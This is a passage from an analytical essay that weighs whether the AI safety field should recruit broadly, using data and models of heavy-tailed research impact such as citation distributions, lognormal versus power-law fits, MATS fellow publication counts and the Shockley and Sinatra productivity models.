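# Heavy-tailed research impact and the case for recruiting broadly into AI safety

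## The argument and the people who make it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The field is young and small, and more than half of the people in it have joined since 2022, many through fellowships such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors.

Members of the AI safety field have long disagreed about how many people it should recruit. Both camps start from the observation that a few researchers seem to account for much of what a field achieves. Some conclude that AI safety should recruit many people, because any one of them may turn out to be exceptional. Others conclude that recruiters should look for the exceptional people and spend little effort on anyone else.

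### The size of the field

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a spring 2026 guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025. The later figure comes from Stephen McAleese, who in September 2025 listed the organisations he could find and estimated the full-time equivalents at each. His total was roughly 1,100, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 had been 400.

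These numbers are rough. McAleese counted people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, which leaves out academics who do similar work but don't call it that. Some of his entries are too low and others too high. He counted ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, while a member of the centre counted about 18. He also counted 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a staff member thought that perhaps a quarter of the work should be included.

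As of late April 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the new year. But 80,000 Hours reports an estimate from the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation that fellowships will train around 2,000 people in research and about 300 in other kinds of work in 2026. That is about twice as many people in one year as McAleese found in the whole field, although some fellowships are part-time and not every fellow stays.

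### Heavy tails, and impact before and after the fact

A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough that a few cases hold a large share of the total. The value of start-ups is heavy-tailed, while adult height is not, since the tallest 1% of adults have barely more than 1% of all the height. *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), an informal literature review by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, reports that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the investor Y Combinator accounted for more than two thirds of the group's market value.

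A recruiter learns little from the label "heavy-tailed" alone. Across the domains that Daniel and Todd counted as heavy-tailed, the top 1% held anywhere from 4% to over 80% of the total. Among cooks, mail carriers and others in less complex jobs, where performance followed the ordinary bell curve, the top 1% held 3 to 3.7%. The lightest of the heavy tails is thus almost indistinguishable from a thin one, and Daniel and Todd advise asking how heavy a tail is.

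Two families of distribution come up often. In the first, the lognormal, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Lognormals tend to arise when many independent factors multiply together, as they might if a researcher's output were skill times effort times choice of problem. The larger the spread, σ (sigma), the more unequal the distribution. At σ = 1.5, which the running example uses from here on, a researcher at the 99th percentile has about 33 times the impact of the median researcher, and the top 1% hold about 20% of the total. At σ = 0.5 the top 1% hold 3.4%, a level of inequality more like that among mail carriers.

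In a power law, or Pareto, distribution, the fraction of people above a level x is (m/x)^α, where m is the minimum and α (alpha) is the exponent. With α = 2, doubling the level cuts the number of people above it to a quarter. A lower α means a heavier tail. At α = 1.5, the top 1% hold about 22% of the total, nearly the same as in the lognormal example, but the top 0.1% hold 10%, compared with less than 6% under the lognormal.

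For recruitment, the more important distinction is between realised impact, which is what a researcher turns out to have contributed, and predicted impact, which is what one could expect of that researcher from the information available when choosing whom to recruit. In a lottery, for example, the winnings are very unequal even though every ticket had the same expected value before the draw.

Citation counts, prizes and company valuations measure realised impact, whereas recruiters have only predictions. Inequality in realised impact doesn't by itself show that predicted impact is equally unequal. Daniel and Todd still thought it was often reasonable to act as if predicted performance in expert work were heavy-tailed, but the review left them a little less confident that highly heavy-tailed predictions are widespread. In *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), his summary of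 the same research for 80,000 Hours, Todd called the differences both really important and "often oversold".

### The premises

Put in order, the case for recruiting broadly runs as follows.

1. Research impact is very unequal, so that a few people account for much of the total.
2. Recruiters cannot reliably name those people in advance.
3. Each entrant is a fresh chance of finding one of them.
4. An ordinary entrant costs little compared with what an exceptional one contributes.

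Therefore the field should recruit many people.

Suppose, for illustration, that one entrant in 200 proves exceptional and contributes 1,000 times the cost of training one person. Recruiting is then worthwhile even if the other 199 contribute nothing, because the average return per entrant is five times the cost. Now suppose that the most promising people have mostly joined already, and that only one in 2,000 of the next group is exceptional. The average return falls to half the cost. The inequality of impact is the same in both cases, but the return differs because the next entrants are less likely to be exceptional. Anyone who calls each entrant a fresh chance is assuming that later entrants resemble earlier ones.

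The downside of recruiting broadly can also be larger than it looks. A stipend is the same whoever receives it. But if newcomers take up the time of the exceptional researchers already in the field, the heavy tail that makes a discovery so valuable also makes the loss of those hours serious.

### Widening the pool and admitting more

"Recruit broadly" can mean two policies. One is to widen the pool, so that more people apply for the same number of places. The other is to admit more people by offering more places, which lowers the admission standard for a given pool. People who argue for broad recruitment often switch between the two without saying so, and the premises support them very differently.

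Suppose a fellowship has 50 places and 500 applicants, and its selectors cannot tell which applicants are stronger, so they effectively choose at random. If outreach doubles the applicants to 1,000, the fellowship gains nothing, because it still takes 50 people at random. Doubling the places to 100 would double the expected number of exceptional researchers it takes in.

If the selectors are perfect, the reverse is true. Doubling the pool doubles the number of exceptional applicants, provided the new applicants are as good as the old, and the selectors will find them. Doubling the places from 50 to 100 only adds the applicants ranked 51 to 100, none of whom are exceptional unless all of the top 50 are.

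The claim that nobody can spot exceptional researchers in advance therefore supports admitting more people but counts against widening the applicant pool. Advocates of outreach need some confidence that selectors can identify strong applicants. Real selectors fall between the two extremes, so both policies may help to some extent, but unpredictability is a poor reason for recruiting more applicants for a fixed number of places.

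An extra applicant also takes fewer resources than an extra fellow, since an application only takes time to write and read, while a fellow needs a stipend and a mentor's attention for months.

Recent growth has been more of the first kind than the second. Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) reports that applications from prospective fellows to MATS, which he co-leads, were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the amount of research talent deployed grew by a factor of 1.25. At those rates, applications per researcher deployed rise by more than 40% a year, and MATS has become steadily more selective.

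### Statements of the case

Kat Woods, co-founder of the AI safety charity Nonlinear, and the writer Amber Dawn Ace made an early version of the argument in 2022, in answer to colleagues who despaired of solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. They pointed out that research progress is hard to foresee, citing Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was fifty years away two years before he helped achieve it. They also thought it unsurprising that a field with about 150 full-time technical researchers had not got far. They wanted tens of thousands, and suggested that one of the new researchers might be only a year from the crucial insight.

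The case for recruiting broadly combines two arguments. Woods and Ace wrote that a small number of geniuses would not solve the problem alone and that the field needed many more researcher-years, adjusted for quality. This argument is about the sum of everyone's work, and it would hold even if all researchers were equally good. The second argument, that a newcomer might have the crucial insight, is about the best single result, and it is the only one of the two that depends on heavy tails.

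Their own figures give that second argument modest support at best. They estimated, without citing a source, that a significant breakthrough usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of scientists. At one breakthrough for every 5,000 scientists, doubling the 2022 field would have added about a 3% chance of one. That may be well worth pursuing when the stakes are high enough, but it falls short of the hope expressed at the end of the essay.

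Kidd wrote in November 2025 mainly to argue that AI safety gives too little status to people who found organisations and build the field. He made the case for bringing in more people in his replies to objections. One objection was that the field lacks good ideas for more people to work on. He answered that a shortage of ideas calls for a "hits-based approach", which means backing many long shots and expecting a few successes to make up for the failures. He wanted more contests, bounties and incubators for research agendas, and noted that most smart people are outside AI safety.

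The other objection was dilution. An influential 2022 memo had argued against building a mass movement for AI safety because it would lower the quality of the field. Kidd replied that programmes further along can keep their standards high however many people outreach attracts. That is a reason to widen the pool, provided those programmes select competently. He also expected growth to do more good overall even if the average researcher got worse, which is a reason for a different policy, admitting more people. He gave no estimate to support this expectation. He described the essay as a set of hot takes with less substantiation than he would like, and declared his interest as someone who runs such a programme.

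80,000 Hours makes a narrower argument from the heavy tail. It says in its guide that the field gains disproportionately when highly skilled people get involved, because top performers are considerably more productive than their peers. Some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and the best candidate can be much better than the next. This is a good reason to bring stronger people into the pool, but not to offer places to applicants whom employers are already turning down.

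Much of the enthusiasm for field-building comes from the multiplier argument, which is separate from the argument from heavy tails but easily confused with it. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, compares two ways a person could spend a little time. They could do direct work, or they could persuade an equally talented friend to make a career of it, which would come close to doubling their lifetime impact. She notes that the conclusion depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and on how easily one can persuade people of similar talent.

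She has evidence for the second point. In her team's 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation the team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. But the respondents were already working on catastrophic risks or were likely to, so the survey cannot show how many others went through the same programmes and did something else.

The multiplier argument would work just as well if every researcher were equally productive. 80,000 Hours applies it to BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs introductory courses. Of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached, close to 1,000 now work full time in AI safety. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, the team is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. That calculation counts every career equally, so it is a poor measure of what the courses achieved if impact is heavy-tailed.

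### The opposite conclusion

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave up on mass recruitment because he came to believe that impact is heavy-tailed. Around the end of 2025 he wrote that he had never quite accepted intuitively that impact was so unequal. He had felt that the people who were right early about AI progress had been lucky, and that Elon Musk and Peter Thiel kept being lucky too. Once he accepted that some people are exceptionally able, he lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people and hoping for good results, and decided to aim his outreach at the very best. He added that people who need a softened message seldom think clearly about the subject.

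Ngo changed his explanation of Musk's fortune. He had treated extreme success as a lottery, in which realised impact is unequal but predicted impact is the same for everyone. He came to treat it as the product of lasting ability, which makes predicted impact unequal too. On that view, recruiters can look for ability, and the case for recruiting large numbers loses the premise that they cannot tell whom to choose.

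The inference still has a gap, because ability can last a lifetime without being visible to a recruiter at the start. Ngo's main evidence is that the best thinkers in AI safety are still disproportionately those who were there very early. He is judging people whose work he has had years to read, so this evidence does not show how many of them he would have picked out beforehand. Some who share his belief in heavy tails still want to explain the hard parts of the problem to a wide audience, because finding the best people is expensive and error-prone, and a capable person may otherwise never come across a sound account of the problem.

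The dispute predates the recent boom. Ben Pace's *Comments on Power Law Distribution of Individual Impact* (2017) records an exchange with Jan Kulveit that began over whether the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, should employ staff to identify the individuals who would most shape the long-term future. Kulveit asked his readers to imagine prospectors walking at random over land where the sizes of gold deposits follow a power law. A few prospectors become enormously rich by luck, so nobody would learn anything by studying their habits. Pace replied that people like Richard Feynman had several important insights in succession, which merely lucky prospectors would not, and that one can learn to recognise the habits of thought behind such a record. Kulveit granted that his model was one end of a spectrum and that the truth lay somewhere between the two ends.

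He then recast the disagreement as a question of how many applicants to take. In his view, the less an organisation can trust its judgement of talent, the more people it should take, though it can then do less for each. Given 1,000 applicants, an organisation with superb judgement should take 20 and support each of them individually. One with merely good judgement might do better to bring 100 to workshops, and one whose judgement is much better than chance but not yet good should perhaps put 400 through an online course.

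## How unequal research impact is

Ngo and the people he disagrees with all assume that research impact is very unequal. Nobody can measure impact directly, so the evidence consists of counts of papers, citations and grants. These counts broadly support the assumption, but the size of the inequality depends heavily on what one counts and whom one includes.

### Papers and citations

In a classic 1926 study, the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers per author in an index of chemistry and a history of physics. He found that the number of authors with n papers was about 1/n² times the number with one. For every 100 authors with one paper, this rule gives 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. About 60% of authors have only one paper.

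In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of the papers in a field come from the square root of the number of authors. In a field of 100 people, ten would write half the papers. In a field of 10,000, it would take 100 people, or 1% of the field.

Some later data are far less concentrated. Daniel and Todd took figures from Roberta Sinatra and colleagues' 2016 study of the careers of 2,887 physicists. The most prolific 1% wrote 4% of the papers, and the most cited 1% received 7.2% of the citations. Both figures come from lognormal curves that Sinatra's team fitted to the records, so they smooth over any extreme outliers.

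80,000 Hours quotes, as typical of its kind, the claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times more citations than the other 90%. In the same sample of physicists, the top 10% received 34% of the citations, nearly five times as many per head as everyone else. The claim is therefore about right if it refers to averages, but not if it refers to totals, because the other 90% together received about twice as many citations as the top 10%.

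Sinatra's team kept only physicists who had published for at least 20 years, with ten or more papers and at least one every five years. But a fellowship has to consider everyone it might admit, including people who soon leave. Suppose that for every physicist in the sample, nine others had started out and left without any citations. The top 1% of this larger group would be the top 10% of the original sample, who had 34% of the citations. The top 1% share would therefore rise from 7% to 34% just because the people who left were counted.

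The choice of journal also matters. Daniel and Todd give figures for papers in *Nature* between 1958 and 2008, splitting the credit for each paper among its co-authors. These figures show much more inequality than those for the physicists' careers.

| What researchers accumulated | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, physicists with long careers | 24% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Citations, the same physicists | 34% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
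| Papers in *Nature*, scientists with at least one full paper's worth of credit | 38% | 14% | 5.3% |
| Citations to *Nature* papers, scientists with roughly above-average totals | 51% | 26% | 13% |

Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen (2021) studied more than four million authors across the sciences. They found that the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% rose from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015. For comparison, the top 1% of earners received 21% of world income in 2005.

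### The running example

If impact is lognormal, its spread σ determines all of these shares. The share of the total held by the top fraction p of people is

share = Φ(σ − z)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, meaning the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and z is the point on that curve with a fraction p above it. For the top 1%, z is 2.33. At σ = 1.5 the share is Φ(−0.83), or about 20%.

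The formula comes from weighting people by their impact. The logarithm of impact follows a bell curve, and the top 1% are the people more than z standard deviations above its centre. Their share of total impact is the fraction of the curve above that cut-off once everyone is weighted this way. The weighting keeps the curve's shape but moves its centre up by σ standard deviations. The cut-off is then only z − σ standard deviations above the centre, so the top 1%'s share is Φ(σ − z).

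| σ | Top 1% share | 99th percentile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 3.2 |
| 1.0 | 9.2% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 33 |
| 2.0 | 37% | 105 |

Every row of this table is heavy-tailed by the usual mathematical definition, even the top one, where hardly anybody would notice the inequality. We therefore need a value for σ to conclude that a few people dominate, because impact could be lognormal, as products of several factors tend to be, without being very unequal.

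The physicists' career citations correspond to a σ of about 0.87 and their papers to about 0.57. The citations to *Nature* papers would need a σ of about 1.7. The value of 1.5 is an assumption towards the upper end of this range. It gives about the same top 1% share as Nielsen and Andersen found in 2015, and it makes some allowance for the people who leave early. If AI safety researchers resemble the long-serving physicists, 0.87 is a better value, and a researcher at the 99th percentile has 7.5 times the impact of the median researcher instead of 33 times.

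At σ = 1.5, the top tenth of researchers account for 59% of total impact, and the bottom half account for 7%. The average is about three times the median, and 77% of researchers fall below the average. A programme that judges itself by its typical graduate will therefore underestimate its average impact per graduate, perhaps badly.

### Lognormal or power law

The case for a power law among researchers rests largely on *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012). The study counted the articles that 490,185 researchers published between January 2000 and June 2009 in the five journals with the highest impact factors in each of 54 fields. A Pareto distribution fit the counts better than a normal curve in all 54 fields. Among 25,006 agricultural researchers, a normal curve predicts that about 35 would have ten or more articles, but 460 did.

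O'Boyle and Aguinis ran four further studies of entertainers, politicians and athletes, bringing the total to 633,263 people. They measured politicians' performance by election to office, and the Pareto distribution fitted better in 31 of 42 samples. It also fitted better in all 42 samples of entertainers. O'Boyle and Aguinis concluded that individual performance follows a power law.

Almost any lopsided distribution would fit data like these better than a normal curve does, and O'Boyle and Aguinis tried only one. The agricultural researchers, for example, had published 1.9 articles on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A normal curve with those values gives 23% of them fewer than zero articles. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, objected that the conclusion "does not follow from the premises" and added the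 lognormal to the comparison.

Aguinis later revised the claim. In 2017 Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared how well seven distributions fit 229 samples covering about 625,000 people (*Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*). In 75% of the samples the likely best fit had an exponential tail, which eventually falls off faster than any power law. In a pure exponential distribution the top 1% hold 5.6% of the total and the top 0.1% hold 0.8%. The samples included film directors, bank tellers and grocery checkers, so the 75% figure isn't specific to researchers, but it weakens the idea that performance usually follows a power law when it isn't normal.

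A common way to tell a lognormal from a power law is to plot the fraction of people above each level against the level, with both axes logarithmic. A power law gives a straight line with slope −α, while a lognormal bends steadily downwards. The bend is gentle, though: at σ = 1.5 the slope is about −1.2 at the top 10%, −1.8 at the top 1% and −2.2 at the top 0.1%. In a field of 1,100 people the top 0.1% is one person, so there is almost no data in the part of the plot where the two shapes separate. The top few per cent of a lognormal, plotted alone, also look nearly straight.

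The upper part of a power law also has the same shape as the whole. With α = 1.5, the top 1% of researchers in a field account for 22% of its total impact, and within the top tenth of researchers, the top 1% again account for 22% of that group's impact. In the lognormal example, the top 1%'s share falls from 20% in the whole field to about 10% within the top tenth. If a programme's applicants are already an elite, their impact would therefore be less unequal under a lognormal distribution than under a power law.

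A more formal test fits the rival curves to the same data and compares them. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis did this in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (2026), using US research award totals for 524 biologists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,323 computer scientists funded by the National Science Foundation. They tested the lognormal, the power law and a geometric distribution, which has a thinner tail than the other two. In both groups the lognormal fitted adequately and the power law did not. The geometric distribution did not fit the biologists adequately and only just fitted the computer scientists, for whom the lognormal was still better.

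The procedure favoured the lognormal, because for each group Zhukov and colleagues looked for the largest part of the data, up to 80% of the people, that a lognormal could describe, and then tried the other curves on the same part. Researchers who propose power laws usually claim they hold only in the upper tail, and a power law that fails across the top 80% might still describe the top 5%. The result does rule out a single power law running through nearly the whole group.

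The awards were also less unequal than the running example. The median biologist had a total of 16 and the average was 25. If the distributions were lognormal throughout, σ would be roughly 0.9 for the biologists and 0.65 for the computer scientists, and the top 1% would hold about 7% and 5% of their field's total, respectively. As with the physicists, the data cover only people who had already succeeded, and leave out applicants who never won anything.

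The 228 biologists who entered the data between 1996 and 2000, when the NIH budget was roughly doubling, had a thinner tail than the rest. Both the geometric and lognormal distributions fitted their data, but the geometric fitted slightly better. Zhukov and colleagues suggest that easier access to funding made each award less dependent on earlier ones. A near tie in one cohort is weak evidence for that explanation, but it suggests that inequality in a field can change with its funding.

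The two distributions have very similar top 1% shares, so for most purposes it matters little which is right. The choice matters when an argument depends on people far more productive than anyone in the data.

| Impact, as a multiple of the median | Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | Power law, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 63 |
| More than 100 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 2,000 |
| More than 1,000 | 1 in 490,000 | 1 in 63,000 |
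| More than 10,000 | 1 in 2.4 billion | 1 in 2 million |

Researchers with a hundred times the median impact are more common under this lognormal than under the power law. Those with a thousand times the median impact are about eight times as common under the power law, but they are so rare under either that a field of this size shouldn't count on them. Among the 2,000 or so people whom fellowships may train in research in 2026, the expected number is 0.03 under the power law and 0.004 under the lognormal. These figures come from extending the distributions beyond the observed range. Daniel and Todd advise caution about doing that, and they have little confidence in the exact distributions that papers report.

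### From citations to impact

Citations measure attention from other researchers, and a paper can get attention for a result that someone else would have found anyway. Suppose two groups reach the same result a month apart, and the earlier paper gets 1,000 citations while the later one gets 100. Without the faster group, the field would have had the result a month later, so the earlier paper's citations greatly exaggerate the difference that group made. Citations can also understate impact, since someone who works on a problem that nobody else would have touched for ten years may make a large difference and get few citations. So impact could be more or less unequal than citations are.

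Some measures hide inequality because of how they are constructed. Daniel and Todd give the example of the film site IMDb, where ratings run from 1 to 10, so even the best films can't have a large share of all the points. Reviewers' scores for researchers on a five- or ten-point scale have the same limitation. O'Boyle and Aguinis left out supervisors' ratings, partly because many employers tell supervisors to fit their ratings to a bell curve.

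Impact can also be negative, whereas citation counts can't. A safety paper might speed up the development of dangerous systems more than it helps anyone control them, and other researchers would still cite it. Daniel and Todd point out that the top 1% share is no longer a reliable measure once values can be negative. Suppose the best researcher in a group of 100 contributes 20 units and the others contribute 80 in total, so the best researcher's share is 20%. If some of the others also do 60 units of harm, the group's total falls to 40 and the best researcher's share rises to 50%, even though that researcher's contribution hasn't changed. With 100 units of harm, the total is zero and the share is undefined.

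O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every co-author full credit for an article, so an article with ten authors counted ten times. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether impact belongs to individuals at all. It argues that any outcome depends on what many other people do before and afterwards, and on everyone who shaped the person who acted. Even if credit were divided among all these people, it argues, the credit would spread so widely that nobody would end up orders of magnitude ahead of everyone else.

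Impact can be very unequal even when credit is shared, because a few people may contribute to a great many outcomes. In the *Nature* figures, which split credit among co-authors, the top 1% still received 26% of the citations. This is only a partial check, because the split leaves out teachers, technicians and reviewers who aren't named as authors.

But the essay does point to a real difficulty with shares. Suppose two researchers produced a result that neither could have reached without the other. Each made a difference equal to the whole result, so their impacts add up to 200%. A top 1% share only makes sense for credits that add up to 100%. Recruiters don't need shares, however. They need to estimate what the field would gain from one more person, given the people it already has, and that can vary enormously between candidates no matter how many others help. The essay accepts that comparisons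 between specific actions at the margin can still be useful.

The author has also backed away somewhat from the essay's claims. In March 2024, the author changed the original title, "There are no massive differences in impact between individuals", after a commenter questioned whether it matched the text, and later that month added that some of the conclusions were too strong. Much of the essay is about the harm that belief in a power law might do, for example by putting people off teaching or nursing, or by encouraging a small elite to think it can fix the world alone. These may be good reasons to talk about heavy tails carefully, but they aren't evidence about how heavy the tails are.

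### Publications by MATS fellows

For AI safety itself, some figures come from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which links fellows' applications to their later papers. The table below is based on its counts, which include each fellow once, under their latest cohort.

| Cohort | Fellows | Share with at least one paper | Median papers | Average citations per fellow |
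|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 54% | 1 | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 76% | 1 | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 62% | 1 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 94% | 3 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 70% | 2 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 80% | 2 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 48% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 63% | 1 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 14% | 0 | 2.2 |

Of these 382 fellows, 215 had published at least one paper. In six of the nine cohorts, the median number of papers was one or two. The later cohorts look worse mainly because they had less time to publish. When MATS did the analysis, cohort 9.0 had had about six months and cohort 6.0 about two years.

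The citation figures are averages, and an average can't establish a heavy tail. The 26 fellows in cohort 5.0 had a mean of 41.7 citations, or about 1,080 in total, and 12 of them had no papers. Given that mean, the other 14 might have had about 77 citations each, or one of them might have had 900 (83% of the total) and the rest about 14 each.

MATS has citation counts for individual fellows, and publishing the spread would show which picture is closer to the truth. The spread would still reveal little about the far tail, because the top 1% of 382 people is about four, and one very popular paper could substantially change their share of citations. Fellows also work with experienced mentors, whose ideas and reputations probably account for some of the citations. The σ of 1.5 comes from science at large, and these counts are compatible with a much lower or higher value.

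## Why research impact is so unequal

Counts of papers and citations can show that impact is unequal, but how recruiters should respond depends on the cause. If some researchers are far more able than others, failing to recruit one of the most able is a real loss to the field. If success is mostly luck, the field needs more attempts, many of which its current researchers could make. If early success leads to later success, there may be room for only a few people at the top, in which case extra recruits would mostly change who gets there.

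### Multiplied abilities

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel prize for the transistor, thought that ordinary differences in ability could produce enormous differences in output. For *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he collected publication records from research laboratories and found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ much less at simpler tasks, such as running a mile or speaking quickly.

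Shockley suggested that every paper has to clear a series of hurdles. The author must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper and persist with the changes a journal asks for. If a researcher clears the first hurdle with probability p₁, the second with p₂ and so on, then

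rate of publication ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone 50% better than average at each of the eight abilities publishes about 26 times as much (1.5⁸) as someone average at all of them. Being 10% better at each slightly more than doubles output. But someone who is 50% better at seven and has only a twentieth of the average ability at the eighth publishes less than the average person.

An ecologist who wrote about the model in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* concluded that being moderately good at everything is better than being superb at some things and terrible at others. A reader replied that collaborators can cover for each other's weaknesses, so a bad writer might do very well with a co-author who writes well.

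The model produces a lognormal distribution because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. With eight independent factors of equal spread s, the product has a spread of σ = √8 × s, so the running example of σ = 1.5 needs s = 0.53. At that spread, the top 1% of people at any single skill have 3.6% of the total, about the same inequality as among mail carriers. If people who are good at one skill tend to be good at the others, smaller differences produce the same σ. With a correlation of 0.3 between the logarithms of every pair of skills, s need only be 0.30.

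Output can also be more unequal when a job depends on more factors. Zener (1968) extended the model by assuming that people's ability at each factor is spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The top 1% then produce 3.6% of the output if there are two factors, 8.5% if there are four and 23% if there are eight. Output can therefore be very unequal in a job that needs many abilities, even if nobody is extraordinary at any one of them.

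Of the explanations for unequal impact, this one gives recruiters the most reason to look for exceptional people. Shockley noticed that the best researcher in a laboratory might earn only 50 to 100% more than the average one while producing ten times as much, so a manager would get the most for the money by hiring the most productive researchers. But a test of one ability would be a weak guide to who they are. If output depends on eight equal and independent factors, even a perfect measure of one of them has a correlation of only 0.35 with the logarithm of output.

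The evidence for the model is indirect. According to Zener, Shockley deduced from the shape of the productivity curves that productivity is a product of factors, but other processes can produce the same shape. Some of the factors may not be abilities, since whether someone is "able to work on" a problem also depends on money, equipment and time.

### Personal differences and luck

In Shockley's model, each researcher has a fixed rate of output, and luck plays no part in who gets ahead. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), tried to measure luck and personal differences together. They collected the records of 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, and took their main results from the 2,887 with long careers. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it had ten years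 after publication, written c₁₀.

One study found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers, from the first to the last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel prize for the first paper he published, whereas John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

Most physicists publish their most cited paper within 20 years of starting. To find out why, Sinatra's team shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers and kept the publication dates fixed. The most cited papers came at the same ages in the shuffled careers as in the real ones. So physicists tend to publish their most cited paper in the years when they write the most papers, and there was no sign that they got better or worse at writing important ones. The pattern also held in six other disciplines, including biology and economics.

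Random timing within a career doesn't mean that everyone has the same chances. Sinatra and her colleagues tested that idea with a model in which all papers by all physicists draw their impact from the same distribution, so that people differ only in how many papers they write. The model failed, because physicists whose other papers did well also tended to have more successful best papers than it allowed. They therefore gave each scientist a personal factor:

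c₁₀ = Q × p

Here p is the project's potential, drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for every scientist. Q is specific to each scientist and stays constant throughout their career. A very highly cited paper usually needs both a high Q and a lucky draw of p, but scientists with any Q can write papers that few people cite.

Both p and Q are roughly lognormal. The variance of log p is 0.93 and that of log Q is 0.21, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between papers on a log scale. Differences in Q alone hardly produce a heavy tail. A physicist at the 99th percentile of Q gets only 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist, and if everyone wrote the same number of papers, the top 1% by Q would expect about 3% of the citations.

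Whole careers are more unequal because physicists also differ in how many papers they write, and those with a high Q write somewhat more. Together, Q and the number of papers give a σ of 0.85, close to the 0.87 that fits the same physicists' career citations. Over a long career, luck largely averages out, and the number of papers contributes more to the inequality than Q does.

These variances also let us estimate an author's Q from a single successful paper. If a paper only just makes the top 0.1%, the best guess is that its author's Q is at about the 91st percentile and the paper's luck is at the 99.7th. The author is probably a good physicist, but very likely not an exceptional one.

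If luck varies from paper to paper, the number of papers matters more than the number of researchers. A hundred researchers who write 20 papers each produce as many as 200 who write ten each, and the field has to train only half as many people. Recruiting is still useful once existing researchers have no time to write more. But an extra paper is worth more from some researchers than from others. According to Sinatra and colleagues, a scientist with a Q of 1.2, near the bottom of the range, has to write at least 100 papers before they can expect their best one to get 30 citations. A scientist with a Q of 10, near the very top, can expect 250 for the best of the same number of papers. Doubling the number of papers adds seven citations to the first scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

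Recruiters would therefore like to know each applicant's Q. Sinatra's team estimated it by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts and subtracting the average of log p, so one famous paper has little effect. They report that the error falls below 10% after 20 papers, which looks optimistic. With a variance of 0.93, an average over 20 papers has a standard error of about 0.22 in log Q, or roughly 22%, and reducing it below 10% would take more than 90 papers.

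The ranking of scientists becomes reliable sooner. Under the model, an estimate of log Q from one paper correlates at 0.43 with the true value, rising to 0.73 with five papers and 0.90 with 20. Each paper also needs ten years of citations, so scientists are in mid-career before anyone can measure their Q well.

The team also used Q to forecast the h-index, the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Forecasts based on the first 20 papers were within two standard deviations of the actual h-index for 71% of scientists, and forecasts based on 50 papers were for 81%. Both figures should have been about 95% if the model's uncertainty estimates were right, so those estimates were too small.

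Q may also be less constant than the model assumes. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) presents a model in which a person's typical impact changes during their career, and this model reproduces the differences between scientists just as well. If hot streaks are common, an estimate of Q based on someone's best years will be too high for the years that follow.

The larger uncertainty is what Q consists of. Sinatra and her colleagues describe it as an ability but acknowledge that its origin is unknown and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected a scientist's education or institution. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applies the same model outside science and describes Q as depending only on the success of a person's earlier works. A high Q could come from talent or from a reputation that draws attention to everything a person publishes.

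### Cumulative advantage

In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. If one of two equally able scientists wins an early prize, perhaps through luck, the winner may gain funding and attention that lead to further prizes, so a small initial difference can grow into a large one.

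Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested the idea with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", which also showed how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with zero downloads, so they were separate runs of the same process.

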